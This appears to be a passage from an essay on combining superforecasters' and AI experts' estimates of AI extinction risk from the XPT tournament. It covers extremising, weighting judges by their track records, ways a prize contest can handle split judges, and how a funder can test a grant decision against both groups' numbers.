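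The Good Judgment Project's formula always pushes forecasts away from 50%. With the exponent of 1.5 that the project used for ordinary teams, it would turn the geometric mean of 1.07% into 0.11%, which is below either group's median. That would be hard to justify for the XPT, because its participants had read the same background material and one another's arguments, so much of their evidence overlapped, and nobody knows what odds they started from. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) proves that a fixed amount of extremising can beat plain averaging, but it deals with forecasts of quantities rather than probabilities. To find out how much extremising helps, an organiser needs a set of similar questions that have already resolved. On the Metaculus questions, extremising slightly improved one Brier score but did worse on a logarithmic score, which punishes confident mistakes more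 heavily.

#### Weighting judges by their records

Research supports giving more weight to people with good records on similar questions. The XPT's results on AI progress could justify giving the experts between 68% and 79% of the weight on that subject. Applying those weights to the two groups' median forecasts of extinction would raise the mean from 1.69%, when the groups are equally weighted, to between 2.2% and 2.4%. But participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk, so their records are a poor reason to weight the experts' long-run estimates so heavily. An organiser could weight judges by their records for an essay about the date of AGI and stay closer to equal weights for one about catastrophe.

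### Procedures for a split

A contest can respond to a split without forcing the judges to agree:

| Procedure | Who has tried it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average the groups' credences | Forecasting researchers, but neither AI prize | Gives one number, which hides the split |
| Report both groups separately | FRI, in the XPT and its later panels | Readers can see the split but must decide what to do about it |
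| Let a second panel add awards | The Future Fund planned this | FTX collapsed before anyone used it |
| Send the question back for structured debate | FRI, in the XPT and the adversarial collaboration | People clarified their reasons, but the medians barely moved |
| Award a prize without settling the probability | Open Philanthropy, in 2023 | It paid six winners, but readers disagreed about what the awards meant |

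A second panel that can only add awards protects entrants whose good work the first panel overlooks. Suppose each panel has a 20% chance of missing an excellent essay, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that both miss it is then 4%. However, if each also has a 10% chance of rewarding a bad essay, the chance that at least one does so is 19%. The Future Fund limited this risk by letting the superforecasters give only one large award per proposition. A second panel would offer less protection if both panels came from the same community and tended to make the same mistakes.

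Structured debate is better for finding out why judges disagree than for producing a single verdict. It showed, for example, that many sceptics expected danger from AI after 2100. A contest could use this to write a clearer question, but would need to pay for weeks of the judges' time.

Open Philanthropy's approach let it reward useful arguments without choosing between them, but the awards confused some readers. One commenter on its announcement was "really quite upset" that the sceptical winners made the organisation look less worried just as the danger had become urgent. Publishing each judge's credence before and after reading the entries, even anonymously, would have shown whether that impression was right.

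A commenter on Schukraft and Favaloro's announcement suggested a second contest to look for a wider consensus. This would separate what changes a funder's mind from what a broader group of judges finds convincing. The second contest would need different judges as well as a different question.

### Whose number should a funder adopt?

One reason for funders to move their estimates towards the superforecasters' is that superforecasters have shown they can estimate probabilities accurately on many subjects, while most funders have no comparable record. Alexander adds that he wants people who think the moon landing was fake to trust the experts over their own reasoning, so he would be a hypocrite if he never deferred himself. His argument applies to the AI experts as well as the superforecasters, and both groups estimated a far lower chance of extinction than his own 33%.

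Alexander ended at between 20% and 25%. That gives the AI experts' median 27% to 43% of the weight under an arithmetic mean, but only 14% to 24% under a geometric mean of odds. He didn't use either formula. He was reluctant to move further because, from McCluskey's account, the participants seemed to have relied on objections he already found weak. He also considered acting on the experts' number while continuing to report his own. Keeping his estimate separate lets other people combine it with the experts' without counting the experts twice.

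A contest might give AI experts more weight because AI may be changing too fast for past trends to be a good guide. Karger told 80,000 Hours that superforecasters have proved accurate in ordinary times, but that perhaps only people at the frontier understand what is new about large language models. The experts also forecast AI test scores and training costs better than the superforecasters did, which supports this view.

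AI expertise is less obviously relevant to forecasting what society will do with AI than to forecasting what AI will be able to do. Before the XPT ended, AI experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Such growth depends not only on what AI can do but also on how quickly businesses adopt it and how governments regulate it. Knowing how to train a model gives someone little practice in forecasting adoption or regulation. A funder could reasonably trust AI experts more on capabilities and ask economists and political scientists about the consequences.

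Karger does not think a funder should assume that the truth lies between the two groups, since both medians could be too high or too low. Averaging them would not correct an error that both groups share. The experts most worried about AI may have been too busy trying to reduce the danger to enter a long tournament. Three superforecasters told Karger they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong and the risks were not serious, so the superforecasters who did enter may have been unusually worried.

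He instead recommends working out the decision with each group's estimate to see whether the answer changes. For example, a $10 million grant might cut the risk of extinction by one ten-thousandth of its current level. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, the grant would save 24,000 lives in expectation if the experts' 3% is right, at about $420 each. If the superforecasters' 0.38% is right, it would save 3,040, at about $3,300 each. A funder willing to pay $5,000 per life would make the grant on either estimate, so it wouldn't need to decide which group is right.

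A funder with a limit of $1,000 per life would need the risk to be at least 1.25%. Only the experts' estimate is that high. The arithmetic mean of the two groups' estimates, 1.69%, would also justify the grant, but the geometric mean, 1.07%, would not. Letting the choice of average decide such a case unnoticed would be a mistake. The funder might make a smaller grant, look for a project that is worthwhile on both estimates, or pay for research on the assumptions that separate them. The grant's effect on the risk is invented for this example, and in practice it may be even more uncertain than the risk itself.

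Some policies depend on the absolute level of risk, and for these the disagreement between superforecasters and experts can change what a government should do, even if everyone accepts the same goal. If a government wanted to keep the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 below 5%, it would already have succeeded according to the superforecasters' estimate of 2%, but it would have to cut the risk by more than half according to the experts' estimate of 12%.

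### Panel forecasts in use

Governments already use panels for economic forecasts. Researchers at the US Federal Reserve track the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has regularly collected forecasts of inflation, growth and unemployment since the 1960s. Karger hopes that repeated forecasts of existential risk will give policy debates a similar starting point. The comparison is limited because economic forecasts resolve soon enough for researchers to see who was right.

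Matt Clancy's study of whether faster science is worth its dangers reported results using both the superforecasters' and the experts' estimates of biological risk, and the results differed greatly depending on which estimates he used. It is hard to find public examples from 2025 or 2026 of a grant or law that depended on either group's estimate of AI risk.

Anyone using a panel's forecast also needs to know who gave it, when, and in answer to which question, because forecasts can lose this context as people repeat them. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* gives the XPT's figures for extinction and then reports that "both groups" put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at around 90%. The 90% figure matches the forecasts of two different groups, the sceptics and concerned participants in FRI's later study. The date matters because forecasts change. According to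 Astral Codex Ten, the Metaculus estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% in the summer of 2022 to 15% a year later.
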